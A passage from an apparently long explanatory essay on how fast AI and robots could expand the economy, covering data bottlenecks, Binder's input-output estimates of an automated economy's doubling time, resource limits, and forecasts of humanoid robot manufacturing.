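Late in this process, machines and data grow roughly in proportion, and the stock of data grows at a rate of at least

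*ω* × *D*<sup>η</sup>,

where *ω* is a constant that depends on how much people save. The rate rises as data accumulates. If *η* is 0.2 and the growth rate equals this minimum, each doubling of the stock takes 13% less time than the previous one. Should one doubling take ten years, the next would take 8.7 and the one after that 7.6, and the whole infinite series would add up to only 77 years. On paper, output becomes infinite by that date and people have no tasks left.

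No real economy would get that far, but the acceleration matters. It occurs even when extra data brings steeply diminishing returns and tasks are hard to substitute for one another, partly because data, unlike a machine, never wears out. The proof treats all tasks as alike and ignores spillovers, assumptions that Farboodi, Koh and Xia consider pessimistic.

They suggest that the version with a fixed number of machines may describe a shorter period when supply chains can't expand quickly. So for physical work, how fast factories can add robots determines whether the economy follows the power law or the explosion. Robot production also affects the data shortage, because every working robot in this model produces data.

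### Forethought's case that data needs will fall

Forethought starts from a possible *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the supply of computer chips stays roughly constant. It would begin once AI matches human AI researchers. Afterwards, AI would learn thousands of other jobs.

The most important objection for robots is that today's AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought replies that by then the AI researchers would have found a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Learning from much less data is possible, since people do it. Today's language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

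Such an algorithm might come from better training methods, models that learn while they work, synthetic data, or an approach nobody has thought of yet. Forethought isn't sure better training alone would be enough, but it expects some combination of these to work.

A learning algorithm developed in a data centre might also work on a building site. Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer to new tasks much better than the models they produce. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing algorithm, learned both. The network design behind language models also handles images, sound and robot control. Developers could test new algorithms on very different digital tasks, check them on a few physical ones, and keep those that transfer.

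The examples support this only in part, because an algorithm that works in a new field may still learn slowly there. AlphaZero could easily practise both games millions of times, which a robot can't do with wet glasses. The network design does transfer to robots, but they still need a lot of data.

Forethought also considers three obstacles to the software explosion itself:

- **Quantity.** AI has improved with the help of exponentially growing training sets, which can't keep growing at that rate. The reply is that better software means getting the same results from less data, and that researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments.
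- **Quality.** Developers increasingly pay experts for good examples. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models. Human experts would eventually have nothing better to offer, but AI could produce better examples by thinking for longer, and it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.
- **New techniques.** AI learned current methods from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote. A technique that AI invents would come with none of these, so AI could fall back below human level when using it. AI would have to write the missing material itself, at some cost.

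New techniques are an obstacle to automation. *Data-Driven Automation* makes a similar point, that people keep an advantage in newly invented tasks until enough data about those tasks accumulates.

Forethought argues that the problems of data quality and new techniques would slow every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to get somewhat beyond human level and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems made each stage 50% longer, the stages would take six months and six weeks, and progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. But the argument assumes that the proportional slowdown stays constant. If good data became harder to make with each generation of AI, the later stages would slow more than the early ones.

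Forethought concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay the point when AI matches human researchers, before any explosion starts. It also concedes that progress might be only half as fast if computing power for training stayed constant, because some software improvements work better in larger training runs. That slowdown could prevent the explosion, although Forethought attributes it to a shortage of computing power rather than data.

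### Collecting data about every job

Even an AI that learns efficiently needs some examples. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience in that job within four months. At 40 hours a week, this comes to about 700,000 hours per job, more than Generalist used to train the base version of GEN-1 for all its tasks. Recording about 1,300 occupations this way would close Goldberg's 100,000-year gap.

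So the recording itself looks feasible, at least for office work. For physical work, head cameras would still miss grip force.

Forethought worries more that companies will refuse to share the data that makes them competitive. An AI company could offer more for the data than the owner expects to earn in future profits, or train a model that only the owner may use. These exclusive models would learn more slowly than one trained on pooled data. But once one company automated, its competitors would struggle to keep refusing.

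Forethought also gives an example of how such deals could fail. Three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third company can demand $4 of that because it controls the only missing data. Every company would rather be the one that holds out, so none may sell, even though all would gain if they sold together.

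The essay's guess that AI would learn to do most work within a year applies to competitive industries after a software explosion. It doesn't cover when there would be enough robots to do the physical part of that work.

### Objections to the software explosion

Critics mostly question whether the explosion can start. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, said the need for data would definitely slow an intelligence explosion, because AI first needs data to master the research process. Davidson was more optimistic that money would solve the problem, and told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way."

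A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a similar objection to the essay. Good researchers develop a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and in a fast-moving field they have to develop it from few examples. AI might therefore need to learn about as efficiently as people before progress could accelerate. If so, the explosion can't be what produces that efficiency. The essay argues that AI could compensate with speed, many parallel copies and constant checking, which seems possible but is untested at that scale. The same reader agreed that learning algorithms transfer better than trained models but put more weight on the difficulty of gathering data in each field.

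Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models an intelligence explosion without any data limit and still finds it uncertain. In the model, AI has to learn a growing share of research tasks and also do more of that work with each chip, and neither kind of progress can replace the other. The central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the minimum of 2 needed to sustain the acceleration.

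An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this isn't a probability, because the inputs only cover the range of published estimates. The share is 0% among the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and 85% among those with the fastest fifth. The explosion is this doubtful even before accounting for data, so a forecast that relies on it to solve the data shortage should be considered at least as doubtful.

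### Do data needs stay fixed?

In *Data-Driven Automation*, *f*<sub>i</sub> and *η* never change, so a given stock of data always makes a machine equally productive. Farboodi, Koh and Xia treat better algorithms as something that makes machines cheaper for all tasks alike. Forethought expects algorithms that get far more out of the same data. A small change to the equation can represent this:

*ψ*<sub>i</sub> = *f*<sub>i</sub> × (*m* × *D*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>η</sup>,

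where *m* is the number of hours of data under today's algorithms that one hour is worth under better ones.

Suppose all tasks are alike and people do half of them when *m* jumps to 100,000, the low end of the gap between language models and people. If *η* is one-third, machines become about 46 times as productive and the share of tasks people do drops to about 2%. If *η* is 0.2, machines become ten times as productive and the share drops to 9%. After the jump, the share goes back to declining slowly, as a power law, from its new level.

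If *m* keeps rising, the human share no longer follows a power law. If *m* doubled every year, the share would eventually decline exponentially, even with a fixed number of machines. It would halve every two years if *η* is one-third, or every four years if *η* is 0.2. The centuries-long tail therefore depends on assuming that algorithms never get better at learning from data.

That assumption looks too pessimistic over several decades, but nobody has shown how fast *m* is rising. Forethought says it is unclear how much more efficiently language models now learn from data. GEN-1 needs one hour of robot data per new task, which looks like a large fall in data needs. But the model had already learned from recordings of people at work, so *Data-Driven Automation* would count most of the improvement as a spillover.

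An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by training older and newer algorithms on the same recordings and comparing how much extra data each needs for a new task. If the newer ones consistently needed much less, many physical jobs might become automatable within a few years of one another. The number of robots would then limit automation more than the amount of data would.

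## How fast an automated industry could reproduce itself

If data stopped being scarce before robots did, growth would depend on how quickly factories, mines, power stations and robots could produce more of themselves. Binder estimates that together they could double every year, based on the US government's records of what industries buy from one another. He assumes that people reinvest all the output. If they consumed a good part of it, doubling would take about two years.

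### An economy that makes only machines

Imagine an economy that uses machines to make machines and makes nothing else. Its machines are worth 1.5 years of output, and 6% of them wear out each year. So $150 of machines produces $100 of new ones a year, and $9 of that replaces old ones. The other $91 goes into expansion:

*g* = 1 ÷ 1.5 − 0.06 ≈ 0.61 a year.

New machines start work as soon as they exist, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ 0.61, or 1.1 years. The growth rate of 0.61 is the growth models' *sA* − *δ* with all output reinvested. It is called the economy's self-reproduction rate, or the Von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it for an economy with many goods.

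The result depends heavily on how much capital it takes to produce a year's output. If capital is worth 2.5 years of output and 5% of it wears out each year, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the growth rate would be 0.35 per year and doubling would take about two years.

Real machine factories also need materials. Suppose they need machines worth only half a year of their output, but each dollar of machinery uses 50 cents of materials, and the materials plants need machines worth two years of their own output. Making $100 of machines a year then takes $50 of machines in the machine factories and $100 in the materials plants. The total is $150 again, so the growth rate is still 0.61. Counting only the machine factories would give a rate of about 1.9, so an estimate has to include the whole supply chain. In this example, growth is fastest when two-thirds of all machines are in materials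 plants. An economy that starts with a different mix has to correct it before it can grow at full speed.

### What input-output tables record

An input-output table lists what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aircraft manufacturing, for example, includes the aluminium that goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. Binder recounts that the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the most recent tables cover 2017.

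*The AI Industrial Explosion* combines the purchases of 398 industries with records of their buildings and equipment. In a growing economy, the output of each good has to cover three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output. *Ax* is the output that industries use up, such as the steel in a car, and *Dx* is the output that replaces worn-out equipment. *B* is the equipment and buildings each industry needs per dollar of output, so *gBx* is the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*. With household consumption and exports set to zero, the highest *g* that satisfies the equation is the self-reproduction rate, and the matching *x* gives the mix of industries that achieves it.

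In that mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output in the present economy to 17%, primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

The records of capital are less detailed than the records of purchases and cover only about 70 broad industries. Binder therefore assumes that each of the 398 detailed industries needs as much capital per dollar of output as the broad group it belongs to. Because capital needs largely determine the growth rate, the result is less precise than the number of industries suggests.

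### Running the machines for longer

Most factories stand idle for part of the week, and robots could keep them running. Binder therefore calculates the rate for four levels of factory use, at first assuming that labour costs nothing.

| Use of equipment | What it means | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Plants run as they do now | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Full production | Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 11 months |
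| Emergency | Staffing around the clock, with stops for maintenance and cooling | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Every hour of the week | No stops at all | 1.38 | 6 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between the last two levels. These figures assume that heavier use doesn't shorten a machine's life. If wear rose in proportion to output, the rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points at emergency use and 9 points with no stops.

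### From 0.85 to 0.32

Binder then adds the costs that the first calculation leaves out. Each row of the next table includes everything above it.

| Cost added | Current use | Emergency use | Every hour | Doubling time at emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
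| Waiting for construction and equipment | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
| Household consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 26 months |

The robot in this calculation has a $30,000 body and works day and night at human speed, so it replaces about four employees who cost $70,000 a year each. The body therefore costs roughly 10 cents for every dollar of yearly wages it replaces. Computing adds about 5 cents, because a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. The computing figure depends on an estimate of how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

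If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, Binder's table shows growth at emergency use dropping from 0.79 to 0.46, so that doubling takes 18 months. That is a significant drop, although he writes in his later summary that a tenfold increase would not affect the growth rate significantly. Today's robots could easily be that expensive for the work they do. A $30,000 robot that works at half speed for 40 hours a week costs eight times as much per worker replaced as the one in the model. At UBTECH's average price, it would cost nearly 30 times as much. The speed and reliability of robots therefore greatly affect growth, even in an economy where robots are a tiny share of output.

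Binder doubles the capital that mines and wells need, to account for poorer ores and the cost of replacing fossil fuels.

The faster an economy grows, the more construction time adds to the effective cost of a building. If a factory takes a year to build, its materials wait about six months on average before it opens, because some go in on the first day and others just before opening. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. An economy growing at 0.59 a year expands by about a third in six months, so the wait raises the effective cost of every building by about a third. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, so Binder's assumption for buildings is at the fast end of current practice.

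The last step allows people to consume some of the output. Binder uses a standard rule for how much a society should save:

growth = (*g* − *ρ*) ÷ *η*,

where *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. His results match a discount rate of about 10% a year and an *η* of 1.5. Published estimates of *η* run from about 1 to 2, which would put the doubling time anywhere from 1.4 to 2.8 years.

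Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment higher than this rule implies. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one of them reinvests only half. After two years, the country that reinvests everything produces about twice as much as the other. Fear of falling behind might keep reinvestment high in rival states, but this argument applies less to voters in a country that feels secure.

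The method gives similar results outside the United States. Across 16 rich countries with usable data, the free-labour rate at current use averages 0.54 and ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. Binder told a reader that he could not find reliable data for China, where most humanoid robots now work, but would expect somewhat faster growth there because Chinese production uses more labour and less capital.

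### Why the first doubling takes years

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries to grow at these rates, with too little capacity for making machine tools, motors and metals.

Even so, a small start would not delay the change by much. Suppose investors put a fixed share of GDP each year into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% of GDP, about what the United States now spends on buildings, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Cutting investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only about seven years because the sector soon grows more from reinvesting its own output than from outside money.

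For a more realistic estimate, Binder models the transition across 71 industries. A planner decides each industry's output and investment, subject to existing capacity, while household consumption stays at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Electricity takes longest because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats utilities, which are mostly energy, as the best single measure of the economy's size.

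| Use of equipment | Utilities reach 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Emergency | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

These figures exclude construction time. If new capital takes half a year to build and half of GDP goes into investment, the first doubling at emergency use takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Investing more than about 70% of GDP doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't absorb the money any faster. Tearing down buildings and equipment for reuse hardly helps, because people still need most of them and a house contains little that a steelworks could use.

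In Binder's model, the number of robots rises from almost none to about 20 million around the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. Starting from the roughly 55,000 humanoids that exist now, reaching 20 million means doubling the stock about every six months, much faster than the economy grows. Binder doesn't think robots would hold growth back, because they need so little of the economy's metal and energy. But his model has no separate industries for precision gearboxes or other special parts, so it can't show whether suppliers could keep up.

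At first, most people might notice higher prices. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive for a while. Factories might even hire more people during the boom.

The timetable is optimistic because the model assumes a planner who never builds the wrong factory and knows in advance which industries will run short. But the model also starts from today's economy, and by the time robots could do all the work, firms would probably have expanded the industries that make robots. That would make the first doubling come sooner than in the model.

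### Production methods from 1947

All these figures are based on the assumption that factories still use their 2017 methods, with robots in place of people. They probably understate how fast the economy could grow, because firms chose those methods when labour was expensive and machines had time to pay for themselves.

Binder also calculated what would happen if methods changed without any new technology. Automated firms would not need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. They could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so for nearly all of that time the machine would contribute a negligible share of output.

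Some of the best methods are old ones. A steel mill in 1947 employed far more people than a modern one but needed less capital for each tonne of steel, which would be an advantage if robots made labour cheap. The self-reproduction rate that Binder calculates from US tables has more than halved since 1947, as firms replaced workers with machinery. When he lets each industry choose among methods from five different years, and includes the other changes, his central range is 1 to 2 a year before consumption. This means doubling every four to eight months, or roughly every seven to fourteen months under the same consumption rule as before.

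Removing offices is the most certain of these gains. The estimates of how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become are much weaker, because the AI model Claude supplied them and Binder had no measurements to check them against. He also did not recalculate how quickly the faster economy would use up its resources.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Binder starts with machines that can already do everything. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*, published by Forethought, starts earlier, when AI can do office work but robots can't yet replace manual workers. In the explosion they describe, robots and factories build more robots and factories at an accelerating pace. They divide it into three stages: AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories and nanotechnology.

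In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them as they worked. AI could also redesign whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could grow about tenfold during this stage. Better guidance would double what each worker produces, better management would triple what firms produce, and former office workers would double the manual workforce.

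The factor of three for management looks high. It assumes that ordinary firms could match the most productive ones, which produce about three times the average. Binder uses a smaller gap, with plants near the top producing about 50% more than average from the same inputs. He attributes only a third of the spread to things AI could plausibly fix, such as management and training, which implies a gain of around 12%. Replacing the tripling with that figure reduces Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold increase to a factor of about four and a half. That would still be very large, but the extra workers would also need tools and machines, and people might not accept constant monitoring.

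Autonomous robot factories come next. Davidson and Hadshar expect many of the first machines to be humanoid because existing equipment suits human workers, with more specialised designs taking over later. They estimate in two ways how quickly the robots could double in number:

- **Factories.** US manufacturers own physical capital worth about twice the value they add each year, so factories that only made more factories would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI control could shorten this by a factor of two to four, while construction time would lengthen it somewhat. They settle on a year or less.
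- **Robots.** A $100,000 robot that does the work of six ordinary labourers, by working around the clock and at twice the average productivity, would earn back its price in five months. But making so many robots would require new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive. This raises the estimate to one or two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one.

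The factory estimate agrees with Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling, which is reassuring, but the two are not fully independent because both compare the value of machines with the value of what they produce, and both assume full automation. The factory estimate also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

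Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate from there because manufacturers get better with practice. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times, and cheaper robots can copy themselves faster. They estimate that one to five doublings of the robot stock would double its growth rate. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the stock, and the first three took a year each, the stock would grow 64-fold in four and a half years, instead of the six years it would take at a constant growth rate. Research that continued while production grew also contributed to past cost reductions, so practice alone might lower costs less.

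### Doublings within months or weeks

Carl Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, expects still faster growth. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* describes a machine economy that copies all its parts every few months, and suggests that this could take even less time because some complex organisms reproduce in days.

Forethought uses similar comparisons for the upper limit of its third stage, when very small machines assemble products. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill also discuss a case for weekly doublings.

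Animals show that physics allows complicated machines to copy themselves quickly, but not that steelworks and chip factories could do so. A rat finds its food ready-made, whereas an industrial economy has to mine and refine everything it uses. A listener to the podcast commented that tooling and supply chains had always held manufacturing back more than design had.

A reader of Binder's series proposed getting around this with smaller machines. Many industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, and he calculated that a miniature machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks. It could later build full-sized machines. He acknowledged that ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and nobody has built such a workshop. For the first years after full automation, Binder's figures seem the better guide, because they describe equipment that already exists.

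Shulman also answered the objection that nobody could build power stations and factories hundreds of times faster than now. He pointed out that construction has already grown by far more than that since the Stone Age, because the number of builders grew too. Many rich countries restrict building, but according to 80,000 Hours, he thinks they would loosen the rules where the gains were large enough, as the rapid construction of cities in China and Dubai suggests.

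### Oil, electricity and metals

Oil would be the first resource to run short. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that people have used about half of the 3,100 billion barrels that current technology can recover. Doubling the world's capital stock would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel burned in the process. Growing it fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion, more than the 1,500 billion left. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

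A reader objected that factories can make oil from coal or natural gas, and some already do. Binder agreed that there are many substitutes and said his limit applied only to today's production methods.

Electricity from other sources needs more capital. These rates are for emergency use. They include robot and computing costs but do not account for construction time or consumption.

| Energy source, at projected 2030 costs | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
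|---|---|---|
| Present fossil-based mix | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

Binder's main calculation allows for a fall only to 0.70, which fits solar panels without batteries better than a supply that works at night. If the economy ran on nuclear power or on solar with storage, and construction time slowed it by the same proportion as before, it would double in a bit under two years with full reinvestment, or in three to four years if some output were consumed. A reader argued that four hours of batteries would fall far short of a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Electricity therefore looks like a more serious constraint on growth than it does in the headline figures.

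Metals matter less, because iron and aluminium are abundant and steel dominates the materials a growing economy needs. Copper is the most restrictive of the common metals, because the average ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. An economy ten times larger would need over three times as much mining capital per tonne. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, although motors would be about 30% larger. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

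Some rare metals would be harder to replace, including dysprosium, which helps magnets work at high temperatures. Another reader calculated that extracting enough gold and silver from ordinary rock to meet current use would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of these metals as prices rose, but electronics depends on gold.

Heat sets a more distant limit. Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, and 80,000 Hours calls this the hardest of Earth's physical limits to engineer around. Shulman considers using 5 or 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even 5% would be about a thousand times present energy use, which takes ten doublings. At one doubling a year, growth on Earth would reach this limit in about a decade.

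### What dollar tables can miss

Input-output tables are in dollars, and Binder uses the dollar amounts as a proxy for physical quantities such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. This works when an industry sells similar products at similar prices, but it works less well when a category mixes ordinary goods with a few that are very hard to make, because a cheap part can be just as necessary as an expensive one.

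Computer chips are the clearest example of a possible bottleneck. A reader of the series thought the most advanced chip factories could prevent output from doubling every year, because they are complex and take a long time to build. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital needed, so the economy could make up for slow construction by starting more factories at once. The reader doubted that money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly, and suggested chips might become the limit after several doublings. Binder acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail and that grouping them into a larger category could be hiding the problem.

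The main calculation also assumes no foreign trade. That makes sense for the whole world but less so for one country trying to grow on its own, which would have to replace every imported part and material or keep depending on foreign suppliers that might be growing more slowly. The transition model keeps existing trade but requires all additional production to come from domestic factories.

### Who would buy the output?

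One reader asked who would buy a car every other day. On this view, someone must want the extra output, so production can't grow faster than demand for long.

Another reader answered that automated factories could keep expanding whether or not people wanted their products, and that military rivalry could absorb any amount of production. The first reader replied that these were unusual scenarios, not ordinary economic growth.

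Ordinary demand would be enough to sustain growth at first. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Many people can't afford that standard now, and might be less able to if robots took their jobs, so this demand would depend partly on who owned the machines. After that, new products, rivalry between states or something else would have to create demand for more output.

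Governments could also forbid the expansion. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder doubts that one country could stop it alone, since production would move to countries that allowed it.

### Full automation as a starting point

*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* argues that multiplying the capital stock by ten in ten years would be far too expensive with today's technology. It would require growth of about 26% a year, roughly twice the 13% the essay cites for South Korea. Even with some output going to consumption, Binder's economy would grow its capital tenfold in about seven years. The essay adds that far better capital goods could make unprecedented growth possible, and a robot able to staff a factory would be one such good.

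*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted it commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder takes a similar view, writing that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

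His calculations are also of little use for understanding a partly automated economy. If one task in twenty still needed people, automation could raise output at most twentyfold, and an economy doubling every year would reach that limit in a little over four years. Robots would then have to learn the remaining tasks for growth to continue at that pace.

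## How fast humanoid robots could be manufactured

In Binder's model, the transition requires about 20 million robots by its fourth year, but the model has no separate industries for their specialized parts. Denain and Rivière estimated for Epoch AI how fast manufacturers could expand the supply of those parts and build factories to assemble the robots. They think the world could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 if demand took off at the end of 2027. Todd estimates about a billion a year within five years, based on the total weight of the cars the world produces each year.

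### Epoch AI's scenario

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become able to do most manual work. This would cause a demand shock, a sudden rise in demand that pushes manufacturers to expand far faster than before, and lack of money would no longer limit them. The study assumes that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, without superintelligent AI and before robots can do much to build more robots. Its estimates therefore apply to the first few years after the shock and are probably too pessimistic for later years.

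It begins with recent trends for five kinds of robot.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | About 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Four-legged | About 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security, surveillance |
| Robotic arm | About 570,000 | 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Drone | About 16 million | 2.7 years | Various, with a recent military surge |
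| Wheeled | About 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaning |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière call this very speculative, because production is still tiny and few buyers want the robots for productive work. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more, since those already have practical uses and Chinese makers now sell them from about $1,600.

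For humanoids, they assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when output would be about 200,000 a year. That looks reasonable so far, since the 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 amount to 64,000 a year, and reaching 200,000 by the end of 2027 would take a doubling roughly every ten months.

### What wars did to production

Denain and Rivière estimated the effect of a demand shock by comparing how fast output grew before and after several wartime shocks. A multiplier of 2.8 in the table means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's.

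| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

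They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. A nine-month doubling time means that humanoid output grows about 2.52 times a year before the shock, so yearly output three years later would be

200,000 × (2.52 × *m*)<sup>3</sup>,

where *m* is the ratio in the last column. This gives about 9 million robots a year if *m* is 1.4 and 34 million if it is 2.2, which Denain and Rivière round to 10 to 30 million.

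Fighter planes are about as complex as humanoids, and American car factories switched to military production much as they might switch to robots. But the wartime government could redirect whole industries, which it probably would not do for robots in peacetime. Tanks have the most similar starting point, because US tank output was already growing about 2.6 times a year. At the wartime tank rate, humanoid production would reach 18 million a year. The Soviet figure may understate what a peaceful economy could do, since the Soviet Union was fighting on its own territory.

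Synthetic rubber production started from almost nothing, so its large multiplier is a poor guide to how fast an industry with existing production lines can grow. It is more useful as a warning that production of new parts could take years to build up, since the United States needed four years to build its synthetic rubber industry even with enormous government funding.

Drone makers in Ukraine began in workshops rather than conventional factories and reached more than 2 million drones a year. This suggests that production of simple robots could grow quickly, but it is a poor guide to machines with dozens of precise joints. The table's growth rate of 32% a year seems too slow for that history, so the row probably covers a wider group of drones. Artillery shells are much simpler than robots, but their production shows what happened when governments placed large orders without putting their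 economies on a war footing. A robot that could replace most manual labour would give private companies a much stronger reason to invest than those orders did.

The range depends as much on the starting trend as on the wars. Even without a shock, output that doubled every nine months would grow 16-fold in three years, to 3.2 million robots. If present growth reflects a fad among laboratories and entertainers, the whole range is too high.

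### Building and converting factories

New robot production can't rise much above its trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think robot makers in China could do it in six to nine months with unlimited money. Ten to twelve months is more usual in China, and in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Besides putting up the building, the company has to install and test precision equipment, refine the production process and train workers.

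Western makers could save time by converting car plants. A full refit in the United States can take six to ten months. Ford, for example, converted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Conversion saves little time in China, where companies build new factories just as quickly.

Tesla is now trying this with Optimus. The last Model S and Model X cars left their line in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that Tesla cleared the line in 46 days and announced the first production-quality robots in October. That is about five and a half months from the last car to the first robot, faster than the general estimate for conversions.

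Production will take longer to reach full speed. Elon Musk wants Tesla to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). He expects a slow start because the product is new. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that Tesla still has to sort out about 10,000 components and production parts. Tesla has not published how many robots it has made. The first robots will go to a training programme, where 10,000 to 20,000 of them are to practise tasks and collect data. Even successful production would therefore add little useful work at first.

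The Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou in September 2026 with a capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year. The company says it raised its annual capacity from 1,000 to 10,000 in less than nine months, according to NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026). That fits the fast Chinese timetable, though UBTECH may sell fewer robots than the plant can make.

Denain and Rivière estimate how much factory space the world would need using RoboFab, a plant owned by the US robot maker Agility. It has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year, but now makes only 150 to 500. If it reached 60% of its target, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. The figure for UBTECH's 14,000 square metres is similar, at 0.07, so the estimate looks sound. At RoboFab's assumed rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet, or some 20 very large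 factories.

The Liuzhou line finishes a robot every ten minutes, so it needs fewer than 1,700 hours to make 10,000, or about a year of single-shift work. Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* reports that another Chinese line, run by Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision, takes half an hour per robot, so it needs 5,000 hours to make the same number. If the Liuzhou line ran day and night at its present speed, it could make about 50,000 robots a year, provided it received enough parts.

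*Tesla Targets Production Of 10 Million Optimus Robots Annually* (AutoSpies, 2026) reports that Tesla hopes eventually to make 10 million robots a year in Texas, where permits cover about 5.2 million square feet of new space for the robot factory, a chip plant and other projects. Even if the robot factory used all of that space, it would have to produce about 20 times RoboFab's assumed output per square foot, so Tesla would probably need more buildings or a radically faster process.

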